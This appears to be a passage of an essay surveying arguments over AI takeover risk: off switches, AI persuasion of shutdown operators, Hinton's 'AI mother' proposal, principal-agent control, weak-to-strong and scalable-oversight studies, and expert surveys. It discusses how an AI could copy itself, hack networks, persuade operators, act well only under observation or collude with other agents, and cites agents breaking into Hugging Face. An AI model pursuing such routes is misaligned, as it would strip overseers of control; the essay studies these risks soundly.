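Some critics think the comparisons with chess and conquest both wrongly assume that much greater intelligence brings much greater power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes this objection in his 2015 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom claims that a modest improvement in the brain gave humans their power, but Davis points out that much larger improvements earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be as far above people as people are above mice, and Davis asks what would happen if the gap were more like the one between an elephant and a mouse.

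The earlier improvements may have made so little difference because they did not take animals past the threshold that separates people from elephants, the ability to accumulate knowledge. People are already past it, so this explanation doesn't answer Davis's question about machines.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what a system can do from its power to change the world. Like Henrich, they trace people's power to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than to better brains, so they think comparing AI with the unaided human brain is a mistake. AI is also a tool, and it makes the people who use it more capable.

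Chess shows a weakness in this argument. TechSpot reports that every serious player prepares with an engine, but a grandmaster who plays alongside one now adds very little to it. A person remains useful only where people are still better at part of the task.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are far ahead in chess but think few real tasks are like it. They argue that people already do many real tasks about as well as the uncertainty of the world allows. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, a superintelligence would have no large advantage in two of the skills that a takeover seems to need.

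Uncertainty may limit power less than it limits forecasting. A cyclist can't predict every gust of wind, but stays upright by making small corrections. A machine that can act quickly and see the results might not need to foresee events months in advance.

Kevin Kelly, who also denies that minds can be ranked on a single scale, criticizes "thinkism", the belief that thinking alone solves problems. He argues that no intelligence could discover how the human body works just by reading everything scientists have published. It would have to wait for experiments, the bottleneck that Thorstad describes, because greater intelligence doesn't make cells age faster.

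This is a strong objection to stories in which a machine quickly invents irresistible weapons. It is weaker against a takeover that needs no new science. Kokotajlo thinks software might be enough, including programs for controlling drones, breaking into computers and spreading propaganda. Hacking experiments are quick and cheap, because it is clear within seconds whether an attack has worked.

To keep machines' abilities from turning into power, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does and having a way to stop it. These precautions will make a company safer, but they depend on the people who build and use AI, some of whom can make more money by giving it more access. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also had access that nobody had meant to give them.

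### "Just turn it off"

In a 2015 TED talk, Bostrom argued that people might not be able to simply switch off a superintelligence. He asked where the off switch for the internet was, since people find it hard to shut down a system they depend on. He also asked why chimpanzees had not flicked the off switch for humanity, since they had reason to and people are easy enough to kill. He answered that people anticipate threats and plan around them, and he expected a superintelligence to do this better than people do.

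Chimpanzees aren't a very good comparison for the engineers who run AI systems. Chimpanzees can't read our plans and don't know that we have an off switch, while engineers know which computers run their systems and where the power comes from. Bostrom's point about planning would still apply to a machine that understood people well enough, but the machine would have to overcome opponents much better prepared than chimpanzees.

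Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, develop the suggestion into a more careful argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needed, automate the whole economy, let it access dangerous weapons and fail to shut it down. People could intervene at each checkpoint, so they could prevent a catastrophe.

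Several critics of AI risk have made parts of this argument. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would protect people because it would need them to supply energy and chips, much as people need plants for oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023, however, he was warning that AI posed an existential risk.

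Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints would fail once a superintelligence existed. It could earn money by trading, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. It could also become so important to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause a disaster.

Copies of an AI would be a serious problem. If people had a 99% chance of finding each copy, and these chances were independent, they would have only a 37% chance of finding all 100 of 100 copies. But today's most capable models need racks of specialised chips, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity, so a copy would be much harder to hide than a computer virus.

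The argument about copies is also weaker if the machine is less than a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which makes it easy to conclude that the machine would anticipate an attempt to switch it off. But the odds games show that even a far better player can lose from a bad enough position. The conclusion also does not apply to the first machine that tries to avoid being switched off, which might be good at programming and poor at everything else.

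Swoboda and colleagues have more hope for the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt people would do either, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, no leading company joined it.

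A checkpoint gives people a chance to act, but they may not take it. The argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks a catastrophe is inevitable, but a poor reason not to worry, because people are more likely to use the checkpoints if they are worried.

### Could a machine talk people out of it?

Hinton thinks an off switch would be vulnerable because people would control it. When Pelley asked him in 2023 about simply turning off a malevolent system, he replied that such systems would be able to manipulate people, because they would have learned from novels, Machiavelli and the history of political scheming.

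There is now good evidence about one part of this claim. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. Other participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, to show how much the ratings would have changed anyway.

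| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research before the first experiment and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. No individual human persuader's estimate was higher than the AI's average.

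The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits reduced the factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

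These results support Hinton's expectation that machines will be very persuasive, but the AI won mainly by making many claims quickly. It did not have to understand people's weaknesses as Machiavelli did. An organisation could therefore protect the people in charge of a switch by limiting how much a system can write to them and giving them time to check its claims. Those limits might not work on a future system that is also better at choosing what to say.

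The experiments tested opinions more than actions. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the same charity. But £1 is a small amount, and many people like giving to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned that such experiments do not test whether AI can persuade people to do something dangerous or clearly against their interests, and their prediction about that remains untested.

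Most of the effect on opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared. This matters for elections, which may take place long after a conversation, but less for switching off a machine, because the machine might need to delay somebody for only an hour.

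The engineers who control a switch would also differ from the participants in these experiments. They would know they were talking to a machine, and they could have instructions to shut it down whatever it said. But they might work with it every day and come to trust it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it.

The number of operators needed to shut a machine down could matter as much as the machine's persuasiveness. Suppose that each of five operators independently has a 20% chance of being talked out of a shutdown. If any one of them can switch the machine off alone, it has to persuade all five, and its chance of success is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If all five have to agree to the shutdown, it needs to persuade only one, and its chance is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

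An argument that works on one operator may work on the others, so the first figure is too low. Letting one person stop the machine also leads to more mistaken shutdowns, and a company that loses millions of pounds on each one will be tempted to require more people to agree.

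## Mother and baby: can the less intelligent control the more intelligent?

Geoffrey Hinton expects a superintelligence to get around any switch or restriction that people design. He therefore wants developers to build machines that would use their power to look after people, as a mother looks after her baby.

### From Las Vegas to Tenerife

Hinton drew wide attention to the idea on 12 August 2025, in a speech at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* reports that he criticised "tech bros" for thinking that people must be dominant and AI submissive. He said trying to dominate would not work against machines much smarter than people, and called for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants". Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* quotes his claim that a mother controlled by her baby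 is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

Letters in *The Guardian* were already disputing the claim in January 2025 (Withers and Burt, 2025, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*). Hinton later narrowed it, saying in an interview that he meant "much less intelligent things controlling much more intelligent things" (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). At a conference in Toronto, he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*).

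Hinton returned to the idea in October 2026, in an interview with *The Telegraph*. Digi24's *„Nașul” IA crede că inteligența artificială dă deja semne de conștiință* quotes him as saying that people have tended to think intelligence confers rights, yet will give fewer rights to creations that may be more intelligent than they are. He concluded, in IBTimes UK, that "we should make them so they really care about us". Otherwise, he said, people are "toast". Landymore (2026), in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*, summarises this as advice to get on AI's side, which would mean befriending machines in the hope that they return the kindness. Hinton instead wants machines that would care about people whatever people did, and he told Zhao that a mother's care is unconditional.

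On 20 October he spoke at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, reports that he returned to his comparison of AI to a tiger cub and said that getting rid of AI was not an option because it offers too many benefits. He preferred the example of a mother, whose instincts push her to respond when her baby cries, so the baby can control what she does.

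Hinton claims that a baby is the only much less intelligent being that controls a much more intelligent one, and concludes that people will be safe with a superintelligence only if it cares about them. Even if the claim is true, the conclusion does not follow automatically. In 1900 nobody could point to an aeroplane that had carried a person under its own power, but that did not prove that nobody could build one.

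### People who direct experts

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought there were plenty of other examples. Harrison Dupré, in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, quotes his remark that political, business and military leaders often have advisers who are smarter than they are. He asked why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines. (His view that AI would have no drive to dominate is a separate argument.)

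A health minister with no scientific training can decide which epidemiologists get money and whether to follow their advice. The owner of a football club may understand the game far less than the manager but can still sack him. A patient could not perform her own heart operation, yet the surgeon normally needs her consent. Once she is unconscious, the surgeon has complete physical power over her and nearly always does what they agreed. Burt's letter mentions slavery and political oppression, where people used weapons and laws to control others at least as intelligent as themselves.

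These examples show that intelligence isn't the only source of control, but they barely weaken Hinton's narrower claim. The minister may be as intelligent as the epidemiologist but know less about disease. She can follow an explanation, notice an evasive answer and ask a colleague. Hinton has a much larger gap in mind. The day before his Starmus talk, he said that machines might come to understand things that human brains cannot, just as rats will never understand prime numbers.

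Pets are a better test because the gap in intelligence between a cat and its owner is large. Karen McComb and colleagues reported in 2009 that some cats add a high-pitched cry to their purr when they want food. People who heard recordings of these purrs found them more urgent and less pleasant than ordinary ones, perhaps because the cry resembles a baby's. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun says the instincts that make animals care for their young also lead many to protect helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat.

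A cat can get its owner out of bed, but the owner decides whether the cat may breed and when a vet should put it down. A baby's control is limited in the same way. It can make its mother get up at three in the morning, but it can't stop her from having it vaccinated or moving to another country. Cats also get fed on demand, so if that counts as control, the baby is not the only example. If control means making the important decisions, the baby doesn't have it, and Hinton has no example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, which makes his first claim false but gives him more reason to worry.

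Control can also work without intelligence. The rabies virus can make an infected dog aggressive by acting directly on its nervous system, and the aggression helps the virus spread through bites. Engineers can likewise directly change any connection in a neural network, an advantage that neither a baby nor a minister has. But engineers seldom know in advance exactly how a change will affect what the network does.

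### The principal-agent problem

Economists study a version of Hinton's question called the principal-agent problem. A principal gets an agent to act on the principal's behalf. The agent knows more about the work and has interests of its own, so it may serve those instead.

For example, a mechanic can make an extra £300 by replacing a part that works perfectly well. If the customer finds out, refunds, fines and lost business will cost the mechanic £2,000. If p is the chance that she finds out, cheating pays only when

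300 > 2,000p

which means that p is below 15%. The customer doesn't have to understand engines as well as the mechanic does. She needs a better than 15% chance of discovering the fraud, and a way to make the mechanic bear the cost.

People who hire an expert can usually keep more control if they can check the results, hire a rival, or go to a court that will enforce the terms. A patient cannot judge a surgeon's stitches, but a hospital can compare death rates, another surgeon can give a second opinion, and a court can award damages. The arrangement also works because most surgeons want their patients to recover.

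People could still check some of a superintelligence's work. A child can check a completed sudoku that took an adult an hour to solve, and a simple program can check every step of a formal proof that no person could have found. People can accept such results without trusting whoever produced them. But they can't check in the same way whether a new drug will be safe after thirty years, or whether a plan for the economy hides a way for the planner to gain power.

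The agent may also behave well only during the check. At Starmus, Hinton called this the "Volkswagen effect". Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads and found that the cars polluted more there. Developers can likewise watch an AI system in ordinary use, but they learn less if it can tell when they are watching.

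Rival AIs could help people with work that is hard to check. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story. The judges could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But the debaters' advantage was that they had read the story. The judges were intelligent enough to follow everything the debaters wrote, whereas people might not be able to follow an argument between superintelligences.

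A rival is also useless if it cooperates with the agent it is supposed to restrain. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, although nobody had set them up as rivals. Hinton's plan depends on some AI systems opposing others. According to BetaKit, he said only caring AIs would protect people from rogue ones.

The courts would be the hardest condition to preserve. A mechanic takes a fine seriously because the state is much more powerful than any garage. A court could fine the company that runs an AI system or order it to delete the system, but only while people could enforce the ruling. A machine capable of taking over might face almost no chance of being caught and almost no penalty if it were, while the gain could be enormous.

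These methods could therefore work for AI systems that are better than people at many tasks but cannot defeat the institutions that restrain them. They would probably keep working longest where results are easy to check. Hinton is right that they are a poor basis for controlling a superintelligence, but they could still be useful before one exists. While the methods still work, developers could use the time to find out how to give more capable systems better motives.

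### What the comparison leaves out

Hinton told Zhao that a baby can control its mother because evolution put "a huge amount of work" into making this possible. The mother cannot bear to hear the baby cry, hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares about it. Nearly all of these mechanisms are in the mother, so the same cry would have no such effect on an animal that lacks them, such as a shark.

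The comparison describes a goal for developers but not how to achieve it. Egan reports that Hinton said he was not sure exactly how to do this technically, but that it was critical for researchers to work on it.

Developers can't easily copy what natural selection did. Over millions of years, mothers who neglected their young left fewer descendants, and the species survived a vast number of these failures. People might not survive even one failure with a superintelligence. Natural selection also didn't make maternal care completely reliable. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues that a human mother's commitment to a newborn depends partly on her circumstances, including how much help she can expect. She describes periods in European history when parents abandoned babies in very large numbers.

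Hinton told Zhao that a machine able to rewrite its own code would not want to stop caring, any more than most mothers would want to switch off their maternal instincts. This fits Bostrom's point that agents protect their goals, but that point applies to bad goals as well as good ones. A machine that cared about keeping people calm, rather than about their welfare, would have just as much reason to resist correction.

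Developers would also have to decide what caring about everyone means. Hinton complains that talk of aligning AI with human values ignores how much people's values conflict. He compares such alignment to asking for a line parallel to two lines at right angles. His own proposal faces a similar problem, because his AI mother would have eight billion babies, many of whom are fighting one another. She could love two quarrelling children without taking either side, so care doesn't require her to share everyone's values. But if both want the same piece of land, she has to decide who gets it or let them fight.

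### LeCun, Li and the charge of sexism

LeCun replied that Hinton was proposing "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*. LeCun wants designers to hardwire AI systems so that they can pursue only the objectives people give them, within guardrails. The Decoder reports that these guardrails would include empathy and subservience to humans, along with simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Both men therefore want designers to build in something like instincts, but they disagree about subservience, which Hinton does not expect a superintelligence to accept.

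A rule about a robot's arm is much easier to write than a rule about empathy, because a robot can measure how far its arm is from a person. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes LeCun's suggestion that a system could feel "good" when it perceives joy in nearby humans. The system would have to detect joy, probably from signals in faces and voices. A very capable system might learn that drugging people, or threatening anyone who frowns, is the quickest way to produce those signals. Designers could add more signals, but they would face the difficulty Russell describes of completely and correctly stating everything people care about.

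Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, the labelled image dataset that helped start the current period of AI progress, rejected the comparison. "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," she told CNN the day after Hinton's speech. She called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. A year later, she told the same conference that "AI is a tool," according to *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026).

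People won't need AI to love them if it remains a tool, but Hinton's proposal is meant for machines that can act on their own and that people can no longer control, so calling today's systems tools does not answer it. Li's point about dignity is stronger because it would apply even if the plan succeeded. A mother makes most of a baby's decisions, which is acceptable partly because the baby will grow up and make its own, but under Hinton's plan people would never grow up. One of his slides in Toronto said that AI should want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". Unless the machine cared about people's freedom as well as their welfare, even loving care would be an existential catastrophe.

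Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, suggested building collaborative relationships between people and AI instead. That would leave people more independent, but collaboration usually lasts only while each side has something to offer the other. People might eventually have nothing a superintelligence needs.

Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls the comparison to a mother sexist, though not necessarily in intent. She says it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. She cites *Fortune*'s description of the plan as giving AI "the qualities of traditional femininity". That wording is the reporter's (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*), not Hinton's, but Hinton does contrast his AI mothers with what he calls a "classic male view of the world",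 in which people insist on being the boss.

Replacing "mother" with "parent" would remove much of the problem without changing the argument, since fathers and adoptive parents also get up for crying babies. Lee Gettler and colleagues followed 624 young men in the Philippines and reported in 2011 that testosterone fell sharply in those who became fathers and was lowest in the fathers who spent the most time on childcare. So caring for children doesn't depend only on pregnancy and birth. Adoptive parents' care also draws on choice, habit and culture, which may be easier to give to a machine than hormones.

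Boran also reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers do not have. If Thagard is right, machines can at best simulate caring. People's safety depends on what a machine does, so a completely reliable simulation would be enough. Boran doubts that simulated care would be that reliable, because it does not guarantee how a machine will behave when its incentives change. To find out, developers would have to know whether training that people can supervise also has the right effect in situations they cannot supervise.

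### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a small part of this problem with existing models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a weak language model took the place of human supervisors, and a stronger one took the place of a superintelligence. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained the weak model on correct answers to a task.
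2. The weak model answered new questions and made some mistakes.
3. They trained the strong model on the weak model's answers, including the mistakes.
4. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the strong model had recovered despite its poor teacher:

share recovered = (strong model with weak teacher − weak model) / (strong model with correct answers − weak model)

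Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model gets 90% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% when trained on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered half of the 30-point gap. If it had just copied the weak model, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

The strong models usually did better than their teachers. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the much more capable GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to let GPT-4 keep its own confident answers when they differed from its teacher's.

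GPT-4 could do this because it had already learned a lot about language from its earlier training. The weak model's answers, despite some mistakes, mainly showed it which task to perform. A baby's cry similarly prompts the mother to use abilities and motives she already has. People could therefore supervise a superintelligence more easily if its earlier training had already given it something like concern for them, but these experiments do not test whether training would do that.

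The results were much worse on the task most relevant to chatbots, predicting which of two replies a person would prefer. Companies use such predictions to train their models. The strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, and almost none of it on chess puzzles when the teacher was very weak.

Burns and colleagues also warn that their experiment differs from the real problem. A model trained on human writing may be much better at predicting human mistakes than GPT-4 was at predicting GPT-2's. It could then learn to give the answer its supervisor would approve of, even when it could give a better one. Existing models were also trained on many human examples of the tasks in the experiment, but such examples might not exist for tasks that no person can do. And the experiment gave the strong model no reason to work against its teacher.

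Wenkai Yang and colleagues studied conflicting aims in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, a 2025 conference paper. They trained strong models on a weak model's judgements while also rewarding them for something that conflicted with those judgements. In one case, they used a weak model to train a strong one to be harmless while also rewarding the strong one for being helpful. Some of the resulting bad behaviour appeared in cases beyond the weak model's understanding, where it could not have detected the problem. This became more common as the gap in ability between the models grew. Training a model of intermediate ability first, and using it to train the strong one, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

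*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, examines whether a long chain of such steps could work. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. The researchers had existing models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or outwit an overseer, and used the results to estimate how often a chain would succeed. For a total gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, the estimated success rate was only 51.7% in a debate game, the highest of the four. The others were 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10% when the overseer had to find a flaw hidden in computer code, and 9.4% in a simulated war game. Success rates fell further as the gap grew. These estimates come from simple games, and real developers could combine several kinds of oversight.

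## How audiences and experts respond to these arguments

Two public events give some idea of how people react to the claim that more intelligent machines could take control. An audience in Toronto in 2023 heard two advocates and two critics and ended slightly less worried, while an audience at Harvard in 2026 heard one advocate and ended more worried. Neither result shows whether the arguments are sound, because bad arguments can also change minds. Surveys of experts give a better idea of which steps in the arguments people reject.

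### The Munk Debate of June 2023

The Munk Debates are a long-running public debate series in Toronto. The motion on 22 June 2023 was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on neural networks, spoke for the motion. His partner was Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against it.

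Tegmark argued most directly from superior intelligence. In an interview with The Hub before the debate, he said that intelligence gives power, so people could lose power to much smarter machines. He compared a machine with the wrong goal to people who cut down a rainforest for money and drive species extinct as a by-product. He also worried about murderous people who control obedient machines.

In Tegmark's other route to disaster, competition leads people to give up control, without any hostile machine or person. A company with a human chief executive might lose out to one with an AI chief executive, and so might armies with human generals and countries with human governments. People would hand over one decision after another until they were neither in charge nor needed. This version avoids the objection that people start out in control of the factories and armies, since they would give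 up that control themselves. But it requires machines that are better than people at whole jobs, and it assumes that governments will not reserve some of those jobs for people.

LeCun told The Hub that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making jet engines safe. He argued that superintelligence would not appear overnight, because engineers would have to build it deliberately, starting with much less intelligent systems that they could switch off. He also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, saying, "It's not the smartest among us that want to be the leaders generally."

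Karl von Wendt (2023) summarised the debate as a strong supporter of the motion in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. When a reader made a remark like LeCun's, he replied that the smartest people may not always be in power, but the smartest species is. Both statements can be true, because the differences in intelligence between people are small and a leader can hire clever advisers. But von Wendt's reply depends on the single case of humans and other animals.

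LeCun's comparison with jet engines works only if people can survive the failures they learn from. His reassurance was also conditional. He told The Hub that chatbots of the kind available in 2023 would be "intrinsically unsafe" if making them larger were enough to bring them to human level. He did not believe it was, and bet that more controllable designs would replace them by 2028. He had a safer design in mind, but nobody had built it, so "we don't know if it works". So far, companies have kept improving language models instead of abandoning them. If that continues to human level, LeCun's own view of these models gives people a reason to worry.

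Mitchell and LeCun rejected the motion for different reasons. By von Wendt's account, Mitchell thought AI would remain less capable than people for a long time, had no will of its own, and would understand what people really wanted if it ever became superintelligent. LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, though important elements were still missing. Listeners who agreed with either of them would vote against the motion, even though those who shared Mitchell's view of the technology might find LeCun's plan for controlling superintelligence irrelevant. Von Wendt suspected that this difference helped their side because LeCun seemed moderate beside Mitchell, but von Wendt called his own idea highly speculative.

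### Who won?

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Reports of the final vote differ. Von Wendt saw 61% to 39% at the end of the recording. The organisers later published a tally of 64% to 36%, which a reader copied below von Wendt's post. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a swing of three points and lists the opponents as the winners. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* puts their gain at 4%, perhaps because of rounding. For example, a fall in support from 67.4% to 63.6% would round to four points, but the rounded percentages would differ by three.

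The figure to use is the organisers' 64% to 36%. It is still a poor measure of how the debate changed minds, because the voting system failed at the end and the organisers had to collect votes by email. Suppose that nobody changed their mind, but 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents answered the email. The supporters' share of the final vote would be

(0.67 × 0.70) / (0.67 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.80) ≈ 64%

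A modest difference in who replied could therefore have produced the whole swing or hidden a larger one. Von Wendt counted raised hands among the people sitting behind the stage and found almost a tie, and the moderator did not seem to see a clear majority in the hall.

Munk Debates (2023) concluded from a three-point net swing that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing doesn't show how many people changed their minds. The swing would have been the same if 10% had moved against the motion and 7% towards it. Before the debate, 92% had said they were willing to change their minds.

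### Soares's talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised common counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the effect on attendees' views.

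Audience members answered the same questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89.

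The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. A median measured this way can move only from one range to another, so a few people can be enough to shift it by 20 points. When Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range, the average rose about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

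| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. Kestin argued, for example, that language models may be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. A simpler explanation is that the experts already knew the arguments. Only two of them changed their answers, so the result is not evidence that experts in general changed their views.

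The researchers also asked about prior knowledge only after the event. A person who found the talk very surprising might have decided afterwards that they had known only "a little". If so, some of the pattern in the table would come from the talk changing how people described their prior knowledge.

### What moved the Harvard audience?

Kestin and Soares calculate how strongly the answers favour a real upward movement. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 moved up. They compare the chance of this result if each change had a 29 in 35 chance of being upward with its chance if up and down were equally likely:

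(29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6 / (1/2)^35 ≈ 3,734

The result is therefore about 3,700 times as likely on the first assumption. The comparison somewhat favours that assumption, because the researchers took the 29 in 35 from the data, but random changes are still a very poor explanation. We can't tell from it whether good arguments, Soares's manner or a wish to please him caused the movement, because social pressure that pushed 29 people up and six down would give the same ratio.

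A control group would have helped. The researchers could have randomly assigned some people to hear a talk by a critic, or to answer the questions before and after an unrelated talk. They also did not question people again later, and persuasion often fades, as it did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

When Katja Grace and colleagues put a similar question to AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5%. Their question did not include the assumption that companies would proceed unimpeded, which could account for some of the gap between that figure and the audience's 60–80%. The audience was also already worried and had chosen to attend a talk based on a book with an alarming title, so its answers are a poor guide to public opinion. This selection explains less about why people's answers changed during the evening. Dropouts might explain some of that change, because forty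 people completed only the first survey. If unconvinced listeners were more likely to leave early, the average change would look too large.

Soares was the speaker and Kestin the moderator, so they were measuring the effect of their own event. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses, and they report the experts' result even though it is unfavorable to the talk. Their conclusion that such an event can shift newcomers' views is believable, but an independent experiment would be stronger evidence.

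The Harvard and Toronto results are compatible. The Toronto audience heard two critics make their own case, while the Harvard audience heard criticism only from a moderator who was also trying to draw out the speaker. The two audiences also answered different questions. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could reasonably vote that AI poses an existential threat, so the 67% who voted that way in Toronto did not necessarily expect a disaster. At Harvard, 96% agreed after the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although 35% put the chance of catastrophe below 40%.

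### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

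Participants rated how well they knew several terms from machine learning and AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements. Field then calculated which answers tended to go together. People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that people can always turn AIs off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the other view, AI is an "uncontrollable agent", and people who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

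These two camps are patterns in the answers, and many participants do not fit neatly into either. For example, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of participants agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a risk deserves research and that newspapers exaggerate it.

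This disagreement resembles one about the species comparison. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will not accept that it is "in effect" a new species, however capable it becomes. On Field's five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the statement about always being able to turn AIs off, close to strong disagreement, while academics averaged 2.9, close to neutral.

At least 37% of the experts in Field's study had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. The abstract reports that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results that 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little. The remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so the total who had heard of it is probably higher than 37%.

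Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. The participants who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned, but the link was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in knowledge of the idea statistically account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

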